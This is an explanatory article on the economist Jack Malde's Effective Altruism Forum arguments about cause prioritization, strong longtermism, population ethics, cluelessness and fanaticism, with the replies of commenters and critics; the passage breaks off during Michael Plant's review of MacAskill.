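# Jack Malde on longtermism, population ethics and prioritizing AI risk

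## Who Jack Malde is and how he argued that causes should be chosen (2021 to early 2022)

Jack Malde is an economist who writes about how people who want to do good should choose what to work on. Most of his arguments are on the Effective Altruism Forum, a public discussion site, where he has posted as jackmalde, JackM and, most recently, JKM. He has also written a Substack newsletter, *The Ethical Economist*. According to his staff profile at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a later employer, he studied economics at Cambridge and took a master's degree in it at University College London. He worked at PwC and at Simetrica-Jacobs, a consultancy that specializes in social impact and wellbeing analysis, before becoming a senior economist at the Confederation of British Industry. Much of his writing is about academic philosophy. He often makes that work easier to read, then argues in the comments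 about what follows from it.

Malde's subject, cause prioritization, is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It means comparing whole problem areas, such as global health, animal welfare and AI risk, to decide where effort does the most good. Someone doing this would consider whether to work on malaria at all before comparing malaria programs by lives saved per dollar, as a charity evaluator might.

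One answer is longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In their paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), first circulated in 2019, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend the stronger thesis that, in a wide class of decisions, the best options are among those with the best expected effects on the very long-run future. Many longtermists work on existential risk, the risk of an event that permanently destroys humanity's potential. This includes extinction, but also outcomes such as a worldwide dictatorship that never ends.

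How bad extinction would be depends on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about how many people there should be and how well off. Totalism says that a population is better the greater its total wellbeing, so adding happy people is good. Totalists therefore count every happy life that would have followed as part of the loss from extinction. A person-affecting view judges outcomes by how they affect particular people, not by how many people there are. On this view, extinction is bad for the people it kills but is no loss to the billions who never come to exist.

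### Ideas that can change a choice of cause

Malde, posting as JKM, argued in *Important Between-Cause Considerations* (2021) that many people in EA choose a cause without knowing the ideas that bear most on the choice. He called an idea an important between-cause consideration if a significant proportion of the EA community takes it seriously and a person needs to understand it, at least roughly, to choose among the causes that might be the most valuable. He sorted those causes into six classes: extinction risk, longtermist work on anything other than extinction, near-term work for animals, near-term work for humans, global priorities research (the study of what to prioritize), and building the EA movement.

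His long provisional list of such ideas includes population ethics, animal sentience, the discounting of future benefits, the case for economic growth, the argument that we live in a simulation, and complex cluelessness, which means having reasons to expect large indirect effects, both good and bad, but no justified view of whether the good or the bad is greater. Malde included an idea if he could tell a story in which someone learns of it and then changes cause, and he gave two such stories, both invented.

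Arjun is an economics student who wants to improve health in poor countries. He holds a person-affecting view, so the prospect of extinction leaves him fairly unmoved, and he has assumed that longtermism has nothing else to offer. Then he reads a blog summary of Greaves and MacAskill's paper and learns that longtermism is broader than preventing extinction. If humanity survives, people will live in the far future whatever he does, and better institutions might make their lives go better. He switches to researching longtermist projects that make sense even on his own view of population ethics. (Whether his view really lets him count this as a benefit depends on the non-identity problem, the difficulty that acts shaping the far future also change who will exist.)

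Maryam has suffered from depression and wants to spend her career on human mental health. She reads Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, cannot find a flaw in its argument against discriminating by species, and spends a month learning about factory farms. She still thinks mental health matters, but she concludes that factory farming is the more neglected problem and switches to working on it.

Malde cared about these conversions because the stakes were large. He drew his six classes so that value might differ astronomically between them, and he thought it probably differed much less within any one of them. His rule was therefore to study the considerations until one could pick a cause, and then to read only within it. His own history was part of the evidence. Since finding EA he had moved from global health to ending factory farming, and then became quite unsure as he began to take longtermism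 more seriously. When he wrote the post, he had no strong preference for any cause.

Malde expected people to complain about the time all this would take. He proposed making the material easier, with short videos, online courses and plain summaries, and argued that some hours of study are worthwhile when causes may differ so much. Even someone who never changes career may give money differently afterwards. To show that the ideas were not already common knowledge, he cited his own poll in a Facebook group, where the most common response to a question about complex cluelessness was "I haven't heard of it" or similar. The poll question covered one concept in a self-selected group, and Malde granted that it was a single example. A commenter with the username rootpi, who described himself as only adjacent to EA, replied that he already knew of everything on the list and suspected that most interested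 people soon would. Malde had no data to counter this. He added that he had come to think it more important, for the time being, to bring new people to EA than to teach those already there.

### Whether to leave the question to experts

Malde doubted that anyone could take another shortcut, deferring to the movement's leading thinkers. He thought a person who tried would probably become a longtermist, since most prominent figures in EA lean that way. But in practice, he argued, people do not want to defer on their choice of cause, so they should be well informed.

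Malde was firmer four years later, when Tremlett (2025), in *July '25 EA Newsletter Poll*, asked Forum readers whether one can rationally prioritize between causes without engaging deeply on philosophical issues. He did not see how one could. He wrote that intelligent, altruistic people disagree about these issues, often because they value different things, and added, "I don't think you can defer on your underlying values." David Mathers disagreed, arguing that it can always be rational to defer to a consensus of people with more expertise, and that if acting rationally required a full answer to every objection, almost nothing anyone does would be rational. Anthony DiGiovanni was closer to Malde. He argued that someone who has thought hard about these questions may still have basic attitudes unlike your own, so you should defer only as far as you have reason to think that this is not a problem.

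Malde's argument is a good one about values, but his list also includes questions that are at least partly factual, such as how likely extinction is this century and which animals can feel pain. People routinely defer to specialists on questions of fact, so a reader could form their own view on population ethics and rely on specialists for the rest.

### What the commenters disputed

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, asked for something shorter, with only the five to ten questions that most affect the choice of cause, so that people could think it through without considering "every big issue in philosophy". He said nobody had a good list yet because experts disagree about which questions these are, and because the answer varies with the person and with the worldviews one wants to include. Malde liked the idea and returned to it a year later.

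The longest criticism came from Michael Aird, whom Malde had thanked for comments on a draft. Aird broadly agreed with Malde and thought the concept useful, but he was not sure that everyone in EA should learn every consideration. He gave the example of a movement of 100,000 people, with 20,000 working on AI safety and nuclear security, 20,000 on animal welfare, 20,000 on global health and so on. He suggested that a member on course to advise a president on nuclear policy might do more good by learning still more about nuclear policy and trusting others to do well in other areas.

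Aird also disputed the claim that differences within a cause are small. He pointed out that projects in every cause range from harmful ones to the best anyone knows of. Malde answered that only the best projects in each cause matter for the comparison. Aird granted that the spread within a cause does not by itself settle whether the considerations are worth studying, but he held that it still matters for deciding how to use one's time, because time spent comparing causes can't go to finding the best project within one. In 2023, Vasco Grilo added some evidence for Malde's side in a comment citing an analysis by Todd. Todd had estimated that in an area with reasonably good data, using the data to choose might multiply one's impact by 3 to 10 compared with picking at random. Grilo noted that Todd had looked only at near-term work to help humans.

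The astronomical gap between causes was harder to defend. Aird imagined assigning a random person of the kind who might be drawn to EA either to a random project that such a person might think good on longtermist grounds, or to a random project for animals alive today. He was over 95% confident that Greaves, MacAskill and Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* on existential risk, would deny that the longtermist assignment was more than a million times as good. Factors of ten or of hundreds seemed to him far more plausible. Longtermist projects can backfire, and near-term projects also have long-run effects, for instance by changing economic growth or by leading people to care about more kinds of beings.

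The point about long-run effects matters more than uncertainty alone. Suppose longtermist work has a 1% chance of being a million times better than near-term work, and is otherwise no better. In expectation it is still about ten thousand times better, so doubt about the size of the prize leaves the gap enormous. Now suppose instead that near-term work produces, as a side effect, a thousandth of the long-run benefit that longtermist work produces. Longtermist work can then never be more than a thousand times as good, however vast the future. (This cap holds only if the side effects are good on balance, which is just what complex cluelessness puts in doubt.)

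Malde conceded that his six classes might be the wrong ones, and that Maryam had shown only that factory farming beats mental health, not that work for animals in general beats work for humans. He then tried three broader classes: causes outside EA, short-term causes within it, and longtermist causes. He defended the remaining gap by pointing out that prominent thinkers assert it and few of their peers dispute it, but he acknowledged that this was an argument from deference, quite different from his original one. By the end of the exchange he had moved away from the claim that everyone should know every consideration, though he still wanted better teaching material, as did Aird. The case for such material holds even without the astronomical numbers, since a tenfold difference between causes would still justify many evenings of reading.

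### The flowchart

Todd had mentioned an earlier attempt at a short list, a flowchart that the Global Priorities Project's *Cause selection* introduced in 2015. It mapped how different ethical and empirical assumptions lead people to support different areas. Malde thought it left out newer options and gave readers too little help with very hard questions. In January 2022 he posted a draft of his own, *A guided cause prioritisation flowchart*. It assumes a consequentialist ethics in which wellbeing is what has intrinsic value. He planned to link every box to a short guide, and he wrote one as a sample.

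Arjun can serve as the reader. One box contains the claim that future people are as morally important as people alive now, and he agrees. Another is about whether we can influence the future, which means improving it, in expectation, more than 100 years from now, and he answers yes. In the sample guide for this box, Malde's main argument is about attractor states (he calls them "persistent states"), which are conditions of the world that tend to last for a very long time once it enters them. Extinction is one. Rule by a superintelligent AI, or by an authoritarian country that built such an AI first, could be another. Making a good state more likely than a bad one therefore has effects that last as long as the state does. The guide also covers faster sustainable progress, further research, and saving resources for later.

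He then has to say whether adding people to the world is neutral. Because he holds a person-affecting view, he says it is, and the chart leads him to "improving quality of the future" and away from preventing extinction. Readers who give priority to suffering, or who expect the future to be bad, end up there too. Malde saw this as one of the chart's strengths, because people with such views often dismiss longtermism from the start.

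Aird had already pointed out a problem with this routing under *Important Between-Cause Considerations*. Extinction would kill everyone alive at the time, which is bad on any person-affecting view, so Arjun also has reason to work on preventing it if it is likely enough and soon enough. Aird guessed that it would not be a top priority on those grounds, but that depends on how likely extinction is, which can't be determined by a yes-or-no question about adding people.

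Several commenters thought the flowchart's yes-or-no questions were too coarse. The user alexrjl thought that "as morally important" was much too strict a test, because someone who gives future people 0.1% of the weight of present people, with no further discount for distance in time, can still conclude that the future is hugely important. Another commenter asked what it means to agree that humans have special status. It could mean that a human counts for twice as much as an animal, or that any human interest outweighs every animal one, and those positions lead to very different causes. The same commenter worried that a simple picture spreads fast and keeps circulating after it is out of date. Malde usually replied that the guides would cover such nuances, but one reader told him to assume that almost nobody would read them.

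A question about climate change led Malde to notice a gap in the chart. Readers reached climate change if they denied both that humanity can become safe and that a small chance of success is good enough. Malde explained that someone who expects an eventual catastrophe might focus on the medium term, and that investment in green technology reliably reduces expected warming. While explaining this, he realized that such a reader might just as well choose global health or animal welfare, and he said the chart was clearly incomplete even from his own point of view.

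On JackM's list of posts, the flowchart has 44 points and the post on considerations has 112. Malde wondered in the comments whether the project was "a doomed enterprise". Aird called the modest score only weak evidence against the project, since a more polished version might do better. Malde did not make one, and later said interest had been limited. In the 2025 thread under Tremlett's poll, Mo Putera called the chart excellent and said it was part of how he had dealt with the difficulty of choosing.

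### Saving for later

Someone who has worked through all of this may still expect the next good argument to change their answer. In January 2021, Malde advised such people to stay neutral between causes by doing global priorities research, building the movement, or earning money to give or save. He developed the last option that December in *Earning to give may be the best option for patient EAs* (2021). Earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate, had fallen out of favor because large donors had arrived and were already funding the best projects. Malde replied that this objection does not apply to money that a person invests now and donates years later, when people know more about where it should go.

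He relied on two sources. The charity adviser Founders Pledge had estimated that a donor who invests now and gives later has a 70% chance of doing more good than by giving today, and does nine times as much good on average. The average is this high because the donor can lose no more than the original gift but could gain many times that amount. MacAskill had argued that the present is unlikely to be the most influential time in history.

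Stefan Schubert objected that index funds were a poor benchmark. He said that people in EA who took entrepreneurial risks had earned substantially more on average, and that spending on longtermist research and community building had arguably drawn in many billions of dollars, a much better return than the stock market's. Malde asked for figures and doubted that such a trend could be relied on to continue. He then quoted a passage that counted against his own post. It discussed a March 2020 podcast on which a researcher had defended earning to give, arguing that money would at some point be scarce again relative to people. The passage described a model of the question built since then and concluded that this particular argument was incorrect.

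## The 2021 defence of strong longtermism and the replies to it

In March 2021, six weeks after his post on between-cause considerations, Malde published *Possible misconceptions about (strong) longtermism*. He wrote it partly to make himself engage with the subject, and said he wanted to clear up misunderstandings rather than convert anyone. The post has 90 points and 43 comments on JackM's list of posts.

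Malde was defending the 2019 version of Greaves and MacAskill's thesis. They had concluded from it that, when comparing actions, we can often start by ignoring effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and use them only to break ties. Malde called this claim striking.

Their argument starts from the premises that the future can be expected to contain a vast number of beings and that a consequence matters equally whenever it happens. These premises make it at least plausible that influencing the very long run does more good than influencing the near future, even though the long run is harder to predict. Most people and institutions also favor the near term, so any good long-term opportunities are likely to be going unused.

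The effects of an action may shrink so fast with time that its near-term effects make up most of its value. Greaves and MacAskill called this the washing-out hypothesis. In passages quoted by Michael Aird, posting as MichaelA (2021), in *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)*, they accept the hypothesis for trivial choices, such as whether to click one's fingers, but deny that it holds for Shivani, an imagined donor with $10,000 who is willing to fund anything. She could try to reduce extinction risk, limit climate change, shape lasting institutions, give advanced AI good goals or speed up progress. She could also fund research or save the money.

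Malde listed nine possible misconceptions and said which answers were not his own. Three came from Greaves and MacAskill. They reply to people who reject totalism that most of Shivani's options would improve lives whether or not extra people are a benefit. They reply to people who give priority to the worst off that future people could be worse off than today's poorest, for instance under a repressive world regime, and that only an extreme priority would outweigh the difference in scale. They reply to people who reject maximizing expected value that other rules, such as maximin, also favor the long term. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and the worst outcomes are long-run catastrophes.

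Malde deferred completely on that last answer and was unsure that it was thorough enough. He had reason to doubt it. Read literally, maximin ignores probabilities, so a grant that makes a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out counts for nothing. Aird added that replies which work one at a time might fail together. Someone who is averse to risk in a certain way, and who also sees no value in adding people, might have only one longtermist aim left, which is to prevent futures worse than extinction. (He tentatively thought there were promising ways to do that.)

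### Predicting the far future

The other six answers are Malde's, though several adapt philosophers' work. The first addresses the objection that trying to influence the far future is pointless because nobody can forecast thousands of years ahead.

Malde's reply uses attractor states, the long-lasting conditions that later appeared in his flowchart. A nuclear war could happen tomorrow, and if it killed everyone, it would still affect the year 100,000 because humanity would not come back. We can know this without forecasting any event in that year. An AI with badly chosen goals could have equally lasting effects if people built it within decades and it then kept control of human affairs. Malde pointed out that Toby Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 1 in 6 without needing to look further ahead. Malde accepted that his argument still relies on one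 claim about the far future, that the world would probably never properly recover, but he thought this weaker than a prediction of a particular event. He made an exception for speeding up progress. Its long-run benefit depends on the speculative forecast that a century in the far future will be worth much more than a century now, perhaps because people have settled space.

Aird thought the point was important but overstated, because longtermists still have to predict that a catastrophe or turning point may come in the next years, decades or centuries, and that it would lock the world into some state. People who work on near-term problems also make predictions, but about things that are closer and have more precedents. Aird thought the real misconception was that longtermists need very precise predictions.

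How much they need to predict depends on the state in question. Extinction is permanent unless humans evolve again, but much of the dispute is over whether a government or an AI would last. Aird doubted Greaves and MacAskill's claim that the constitution of a world government would constrain later decision-makers indefinitely, since people can amend a constitution or ignore it. He suggested asking how much the US Constitution shapes what American officials do today, compared with everything else that influences them. He also knew of research showing that some people forecast better than chance over months and years, but of basically none on how well people forecast over much longer periods. So Malde's reply works well for extinction, but for the other attractor states it needs a separate argument that they would last.

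### Whether survival lasts

Even preventing extinction this century matters to the far future only if humanity then goes on surviving, and the first commenter doubted that survival is an attractor state. If some background risk remains every year, from asteroids, nuclear war or anything else, humanity's chance of surviving shrinks exponentially over time, and the very long-term future soon counts for almost nothing.

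The numbers in this example are invented and do not come from the thread. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year forever, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 0.999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 0.005%. But suppose you are only 90% sure of that figure and give a 10% chance to a yearly risk of 0.0001%. At that lower risk, humanity has a 99% chance of lasting 10,000 years, so the overall chance of survival is about 9.9%, roughly two thousand times higher than if you were certain of the 0.1% figure.

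Malde made this point in terms of discounting, quoting Greaves's account of a result by the economist Martin Weitzman. According to Weitzman, if you don't know which constant discount rate is correct, you should average the discount factors (here, the chances of survival) rather than the rates. The effective rate then falls over time toward the lowest rate you consider possible. In the example, it starts at about 0.09% a year and averages about 0.02% over the 10,000 years. Malde warned that Weitzman may be wrong, because economists have found a puzzle in this way of averaging.

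Another commenter argued that if people settle space, the risk of them all dying out will keep falling as they spread, because very distant civilizations are unlikely to die out around the same time. Malde agreed that this was relevant but still thought survival was a weaker attractor state than extinction. The argument holds only if the settlements' risks are roughly independent, and a hostile AI that could follow the settlers would threaten them all.

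The dispute continued elsewhere on the Forum. A comment headed *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* noted that if the risk never falls below 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting another million years is about 10⁻⁴³. *The discount rate is not zero* argues that it is unrealistic to expect existential risk to fall to zero after a few dangerous centuries. But *Extinction risk and longtermism* holds that discounting at a constant rate makes sense only if one is sure the yearly risk is fixed, and that some dangers are limited to a transition. For example, superintelligent AI may kill everyone, but the danger may not persist if humanity survives its arrival.

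Longtermists need some credence that extinction risk can become very low, though not necessarily zero, and their case depends almost entirely on that credence. In the invented example, preventing extinction today adds about 1,000 years on average in the dangerous world and about a million in the safe one. The safe world therefore accounts for almost all the expected benefit, even though there is only a 10% chance that we live in it.

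### Cluelessness

Malde argued that people cannot avoid so much uncertainty by choosing whatever has the best short-term effects, because every action has long-term effects, including actions people choose for short-term reasons.

He relied on a distinction from Greaves's *Cluelessness*. A couple deciding whether to conceive a child on Tuesday or Wednesday faces simple cluelessness. Either choice might change history, but the chances are the same for both, so they can ignore them. Malde thought a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which provides mosquito nets, involved complex cluelessness, which he had put on his list in January. The donation saves lives, so it probably changes the size of the population, which in turn affects the climate, animal welfare and economic growth. Malde thought these indirect effects were very likely larger in total than the benefit of the deaths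 prevented, and he could not say whether they were good or bad on balance.

To show why one can't leave them out, he imagined an all-knowing being that does a perfect cost-benefit analysis of giving to AMF, then blurs out everything except the lives saved from malaria before handing it over. Malde would not feel comfortable acting on the one figure he could read, because he would know that the blurred effects made up most of the total and might be negative. He thought donors are in this position when they read the AMF analysis by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, though he was not absolutely sure the criticism was justified.

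Aird denied that there are two kinds of cluelessness. He argued that a child conceived a day later will be about a day younger at any future date, which very slightly slows economic growth, population growth and carbon emissions, so we can predict something about the long-term effects of the delay. A commenter named Denise gave a better reason: an egg can be fertilized for only 12 to 24 hours, so waiting a day may mean no baby. Malde then offered another example, a choice between two similar chairs. Aird replied that one chair might be closer, or slightly older and likelier to have splinters. Aird agreed that nobody should agonize over the choice, but only because further thought isn't likely to be worth the effort, which he considered a matter of degree.

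In Aird's simpler version, a plan that people choose to achieve a goal will usually serve it better than one they choose for another reason. People proposed work on AI risk largely for the sake of the long-term future, which is not why they proposed AMF. One then has to estimate case by case how predictable the effects are, and over what period. Malde ended up unsure that the distinction mattered much. His takeaway from Greaves had been that the problem existed at all.

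Malde's conclusion about AMF can hold without the distinction, but his contrast with AI alignment, research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is less secure. Following Greaves, he suggested that the intended benefit of alignment research may be so large in expectation that it outweighs any side effects. But AMF's side effects outweigh its intended benefit because they are long-term and the benefit is short-term. The possible harm from alignment research is also long-term, and may be as large as the benefit. One commenter gave the example of safety work speeding up the development of advanced AI, and added that such mistakes can persist because longtermist work gets so little feedback. Malde admitted that he had not properly considered whether alignment research might have "realistic downsides", but he still found it hard to believe that people are as clueless about it as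 about AMF. He had to defend this view again in later years. In another Forum thread, *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip*, people disagreed about whether early efforts to raise awareness of AI risk had looked robustly good at the time.

Greaves and MacAskill revised their paper in June 2021, and Malde posted a summary of the changes. They tried to show that spending on AI safety looks good even on very pessimistic numbers. Suppose the future holds only 10¹⁴ people in expectation, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion of careful spending removes 0.001% of that risk. The money then saves 10,000 lives in expectation, or 0.001 lives per $100, which is fewer than mosquito nets save. But Greaves and MacAskill thought no reasonable person would give even partial weight to estimates this low. A commenter objected that they were assuming careful spending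 does no net harm. Malde agreed that ruling out a negative value seemed slightly extreme, but said he needed to read more. The objection is a good one, because a larger future or a higher risk increases how much is at stake but doesn't show that the spending helps.

### Whether it changes what people should do

A commenter with the username weeatquince, whom others called Sam, proposed as a tenth misconception the idea that anyone had yet made a thorough case for strong longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill had argued for a thesis about which options are best. People on the Forum instead used the term for the claim that in most ethical choices one can focus primarily on the far future. The second claim might not follow from the first. If the actions that are best for the short run are also best for the long run, people could plan for the short run, which they know more about.

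Malde agreed that the case was not airtight, but thought it would be a suspicious coincidence if the same actions were best for both the short term and the long term. He argued that even if they were, the reason for choosing them would matter. If cultivated meat were the best project on either view, for example, a person focused on the short term would support it because fewer animals would suffer now. A longtermist would support it because people who stop eating animals may come to care about them, making society less likely to lock in their suffering. If evidence then showed that giving up meat does not change attitudes, the longtermist would have to reconsider.

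Sam defined the short run as 100 years. He suggested making the best possible plan for the next 10¹⁰⁰ years, then for 100,000 years, then 1,000, then 100, and seeing when the plan changes. He had worked with governments on long-term planning, and he guessed that plans would start to differ significantly only at around 50 to 100 years. He added that hardly anyone plans more than about 33 years ahead, so most of the next 100 years is almost as neglected as the far future and easier to influence. He compared planning for different time horizons to travelling from his house in the UK to Oslo or Australia, since both journeys start with a bus to the station and a train to the airport.

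That may be right about priorities, but it is less convincing about budgets, because a 100-year planner and a million-year planner would fund the same work only while reducing the risk is cheap. Suppose a $1 billion program would cut the chance of extinction this century by one in a million. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, at $125,000 each. The 100-year planner would do better to buy mosquito nets, but the million-year planner might well fund the program. If the program cut the risk by one in ten thousand, each life would cost $1,250 and both would probably fund it.

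Aird took a middle position. He would bet against short-term benefits being the best available guide to long-term ones, "but not with massive odds". Longtermists already mostly pursue proxies for their real aim, such as reducing one particular risk, and only occasionally check that the proxy is still a good one.

Sam also thought the case for longtermism had too little support. He argued that GiveWell's case for helping the global poor drew on a historical record, good feedback and expert opinion as well as expected value, and that longtermists had built nothing comparable. A commenter named Max replied that preventing extinction appeals to common sense and to many moral views, and has precedents in research on nuclear winter and asteroid detection. Max struggled to think of a longtermist who had based an important decision on a single expected-value estimate. Sam thought longtermism was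 probably roughly correct, but complained that its supporters talked as if they had finished arguing for it.

The June revision partly met his point about coincidence. Under the old definition, strong longtermism would be trivially true if the best short-term actions happened to be the best long-term ones. The new definition makes two claims about the most important decisions people face today: any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and it does much more good in the far future than in the near future. Malde thought the new wording served much the same purpose more clearly. But because of the second claim, a coincidence is no longer enough to make the thesis true.

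### Present suffering, kinship and animals

Malde conceded that ignoring short-term effects means ignoring current suffering. He said people may be justified in finding that repugnant, and it made him uneasy too. He offered two mitigating points. First, some longtermist work, such as speeding up economic growth, would probably relieve suffering along the way, although reducing existential risk, the usual priority, does not seem to. Second, longtermists make a claim about where the next dollar or hour should go when few people work on the far future, and the returns to that work would diminish if everyone took it up.

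One commenter argued that longtermism most likely does mean more suffering now. If strong longtermism leads people to use resources in a way that relieves less suffering today, the original complaint stands. If it changes nothing, it is irrelevant to the decision. It could lead them to relieve more suffering today only if they had missed a better way of doing so, which they should have been using already. This argument is convincing about money that would otherwise go to the best work on present suffering. The argument is less convincing about money that would have gone to a mediocre charity or a new car, because a longtermist project with useful side effects could leave people alive today better off.

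Some people think they owe more to those alive now than to future people. Malde answered with an argument from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who allows that we may favor the next generation over later ones, much as parents favor their own children. But Mogensen argues that a distant descendant is no more remote from us than a stranger alive today. If we care somewhat about strangers, the weight we give later generations has to stop falling at some point, and a vast future still outweighs the present.

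A constant discount is a greater threat to strong longtermism. At 1% a year, with a steady population and steady wellbeing, everything after the first century makes up only about 37% of the discounted total. Greaves and MacAskill said that such a rate would defeat their argument from the outset. Aird disagreed, because wellbeing might grow faster than 1% a year, perhaps for 10,000 years. Even 1% annual growth over that period would multiply total wellbeing by more than 10⁴³, so Mogensen's declining discount is a much better defense.

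Malde complained that the 2019 paper did not mention animals. He suggested that it might be good if farmed animals, and perhaps wild ones, ceased to exist, if their lives contain more suffering than pleasure. He also suggested that if enough people came to care about animals, future constitutions might protect them for a very long time. Aird welcomed the subject but thought Malde assumed too readily that wild animals' lives are bad. Aird also wanted to include digital minds, meaning possible AI systems or emulated brains with experiences that matter morally, which might one day vastly outnumber animals.

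### Tractability and fanaticism

Malde ended the post with two problems he thought longtermists had not solved. One was tractability, or whether anyone can steer the world toward a better attractor state with some reliability. Efforts against existential risk must reduce it for more than a short time, and institutional reformers must know which institutions would be better and then get people to adopt them. As a fallback, Greaves and MacAskill argued that a donor who distrusts every current proposal can still fund research or save until something better appears. In a comment on Aird's notes, MichaelStJules doubted that this solves the problem, because without good feedback people may never identify a robustly good project, and the knowledge and money they build up may end up in the wrong hands.

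The other problem was fanaticism, which here means letting tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide what to do. Malde took it from *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who modeled a future that becomes steadily harder to predict. Tarsney found that someone who maximizes expected value should still be a longtermist, but that on some plausible views of the world this result may depend on minuscule probabilities. The relevant probabilities are that people can steer between attractor states at all, that humanity settles space on a large scale if it survives, that settlers build structures around stars to capture their energy, and that the future is stable. Tarsney also suggested thinking in thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions. Malde said that the case for longtermism may fail for anyone unwilling to act on such small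 chances.

By June, Greaves and MacAskill had changed their minds about where their argument was weakest. They now pointed to cluelessness, fanaticism and the somewhat arbitrary numbers in estimates of how much good a project does. Malde thought this the most useful part of the revision. They no longer named washing-out, and Malde wanted to ask them whether they had stopped believing in that objection or just thought others were stronger. On fanaticism, they denied that the chances are too small for society as a whole, but conceded that they may be for one donor. They still leaned toward accepting fanaticism, because they thought the alternative was extreme timidity about risk and they distrusted human intuitions about very small probabilities.

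## Population ethics and the disputes with longtermism's critics, 2022 to 2023

In 2021 Malde relied on Greaves and MacAskill for much of the argument that longtermism does not require totalism. Over the next two years he addressed population ethics himself, beginning with which lives are worth adding to the world.

A totalist has to know which lives add to total wellbeing and which subtract from it. In *What is a neutral life like?* (April 2022), Malde asked what a life would be like if creating it made the world neither better nor worse. Suppose, hypothetically, that a trillion future people will live at level 5 on some scale of wellbeing. If a neutral life is at level 3, they add 2 trillion units. If it is at level 7, they subtract 2 trillion, and a totalist should prefer that they never exist.

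The zero point also affects the best-known objection to totalism, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. For any population of very happy people, totalism ranks some much larger population higher, even if everyone in it has a life barely worth living. Ten billion people at 50 units of welfare above neutral have a total of 500 billion units, but a trillion people at 1 unit have twice as many. How repugnant this is depends on what a life at 1 unit is like. Malde noted in the comments that some people argue a neutral life is much better than we tend to imagine, in which case those trillion lives are not so bad.

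### Looking for zero

Malde considered several ways of finding the neutral level. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick put it at the point where a person is indifferent between suicide and living. By this standard, nearly everyone has a good life, since most people don't kill themselves. The economist Partha Dasgupta objects that people in deep misery may carry on because they fear dying, obey a religious prohibition, do not want to betray their families or have evolved a strong resistance to suicide. Malde agreed, and concluded that someone who is indifferent is clearly below the neutral level.

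Dasgupta suggests asking instead what is the worst life we would be willing to create, considering only the person who would live it. Malde sided with the philosopher Christopher Cowie, who points out that this is circular. To decide whether to create the person, we would naturally ask whether the life would be good on balance, which is what the test was supposed to tell us.

Malde also did not trust people's own verdicts on their lives. People face social pressure not to call their lives bad, and the philosopher David Benatar argues that they recall good experiences more readily than bad ones. Malde preferred experience sampling, in which researchers prompt people perhaps eight times a day for a week to record how they feel at that moment. If only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, researchers could in principle add up the moments. Malde knew of no study that had used the method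 to find out whether lives are good on balance.

One commenter noted that such studies rarely reach people who are dying or too ill to answer, and who may bear a large share of life's suffering. Malde wanted researchers to sample them more. Another commenter doubted that there is a precise fact about how intense a feeling is. The part of the brain that rates a pain may not be the part that produces it, so two people could feel the same pain and rate it differently. This problem is more serious because more sampling wouldn't solve it.

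An anonymous commenter did not see how this related to existential risk. Malde replied that if future lives are likely to have welfare near or below zero, improving the future may be far more promising than making sure there is one.

### The summer of criticism

In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) offered $100,000 that June for critical writing about EA, with a possible further $100,000 for work likely to change the movement's course significantly. The money came from the FTX Future Fund's regranting program. The judges would assess how much an entry changed their minds about something important. Entries could also check a claim and conclude that it was right. The organizers thought good criticism was in short supply and worried that a growing movement would defer too much. They noted that many of EA's ideas, especially the longtermist ones, were fairly new and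 untested.

Malde's part in the EA Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* (2022) is hard to trace. JackM's list of posts has nothing between 24 April and 9 October 2022, and it is not certain that any comment under the contest entries is his. But two of the entries bear directly on his claim that longtermism does not need totalism.

In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Lifland (2022) questioned a popular way of recruiting people to work on existential risk. Several recent posts had suggested presenting the risks without appealing to the moral value of future people, since a catastrophe that might kill everyone alive sounds urgent enough. Lifland argued that the danger to people alive today may not be enough to put existential risk ahead of near-term work, or ahead of global catastrophes that humanity would survive.

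The other critique attacked totalism over its treatment of suffering. In *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, Vinding (2022) complained that MacAskill, in the population ethics chapter of his new book, *What We Owe the Future*, never asked whether happy lives can outweigh miserable ones, or whether anything good can outweigh extreme suffering. One person defended totalism by calling it a basic axiom that suffering is bad and pleasure is good. Another replied that the claim about pleasure was an intuition, and that accepting it and rejecting it both have counterintuitive consequences.

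An argument from July 2022 accepted longtermism and used it to support ordinary charity. The author called it the Charlemagne effect, after the king from whom most living Europeans descend. Someone saved from malaria today may also have millions of descendants, so mosquito nets might do as much for the far future as work on AI or pandemics. For objections to longtermism itself, the author referred readers to Malde's post on misconceptions. Gregory Lewis replied that populations cannot keep growing exponentially. At 1% a year, one extra survivor 4,000 years ago would by now have added about 200 quadrillion people. The author had already found that the effect is about 10,000 times weaker if population levels off, but thought it might still be large enough to matter. The argument also depends on seeing extra lives as a benefit, so someone who is neutral about adding people has no reason to count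 the descendants.

Malde published *My favourite motivator for longtermism* in October, a one-minute post that has 17 points on his list. His next substantial defense of longtermism came a year later, in response to a review of MacAskill's book.

### What neutrality does to longtermism

William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, written for general readers, defends longtermism, though not the strong version. Its case rests on three premises: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better. Michael Plant, a philosopher who founded the Happier Lives Institute, was unpersuaded. In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* (2023), he thought MacAskill had presented the premises as simple and uncontroversial when they were neither.

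MacAskill compares distance in time to distance in space. Plant replied that people on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, but nearly everyone in the far future is hypothetical, because their existence depends on our choices. He thought it much less clear that hypothetical people count. He asked whether we can harm James Bond, though he granted that Bond is fictional rather than hypothetical.

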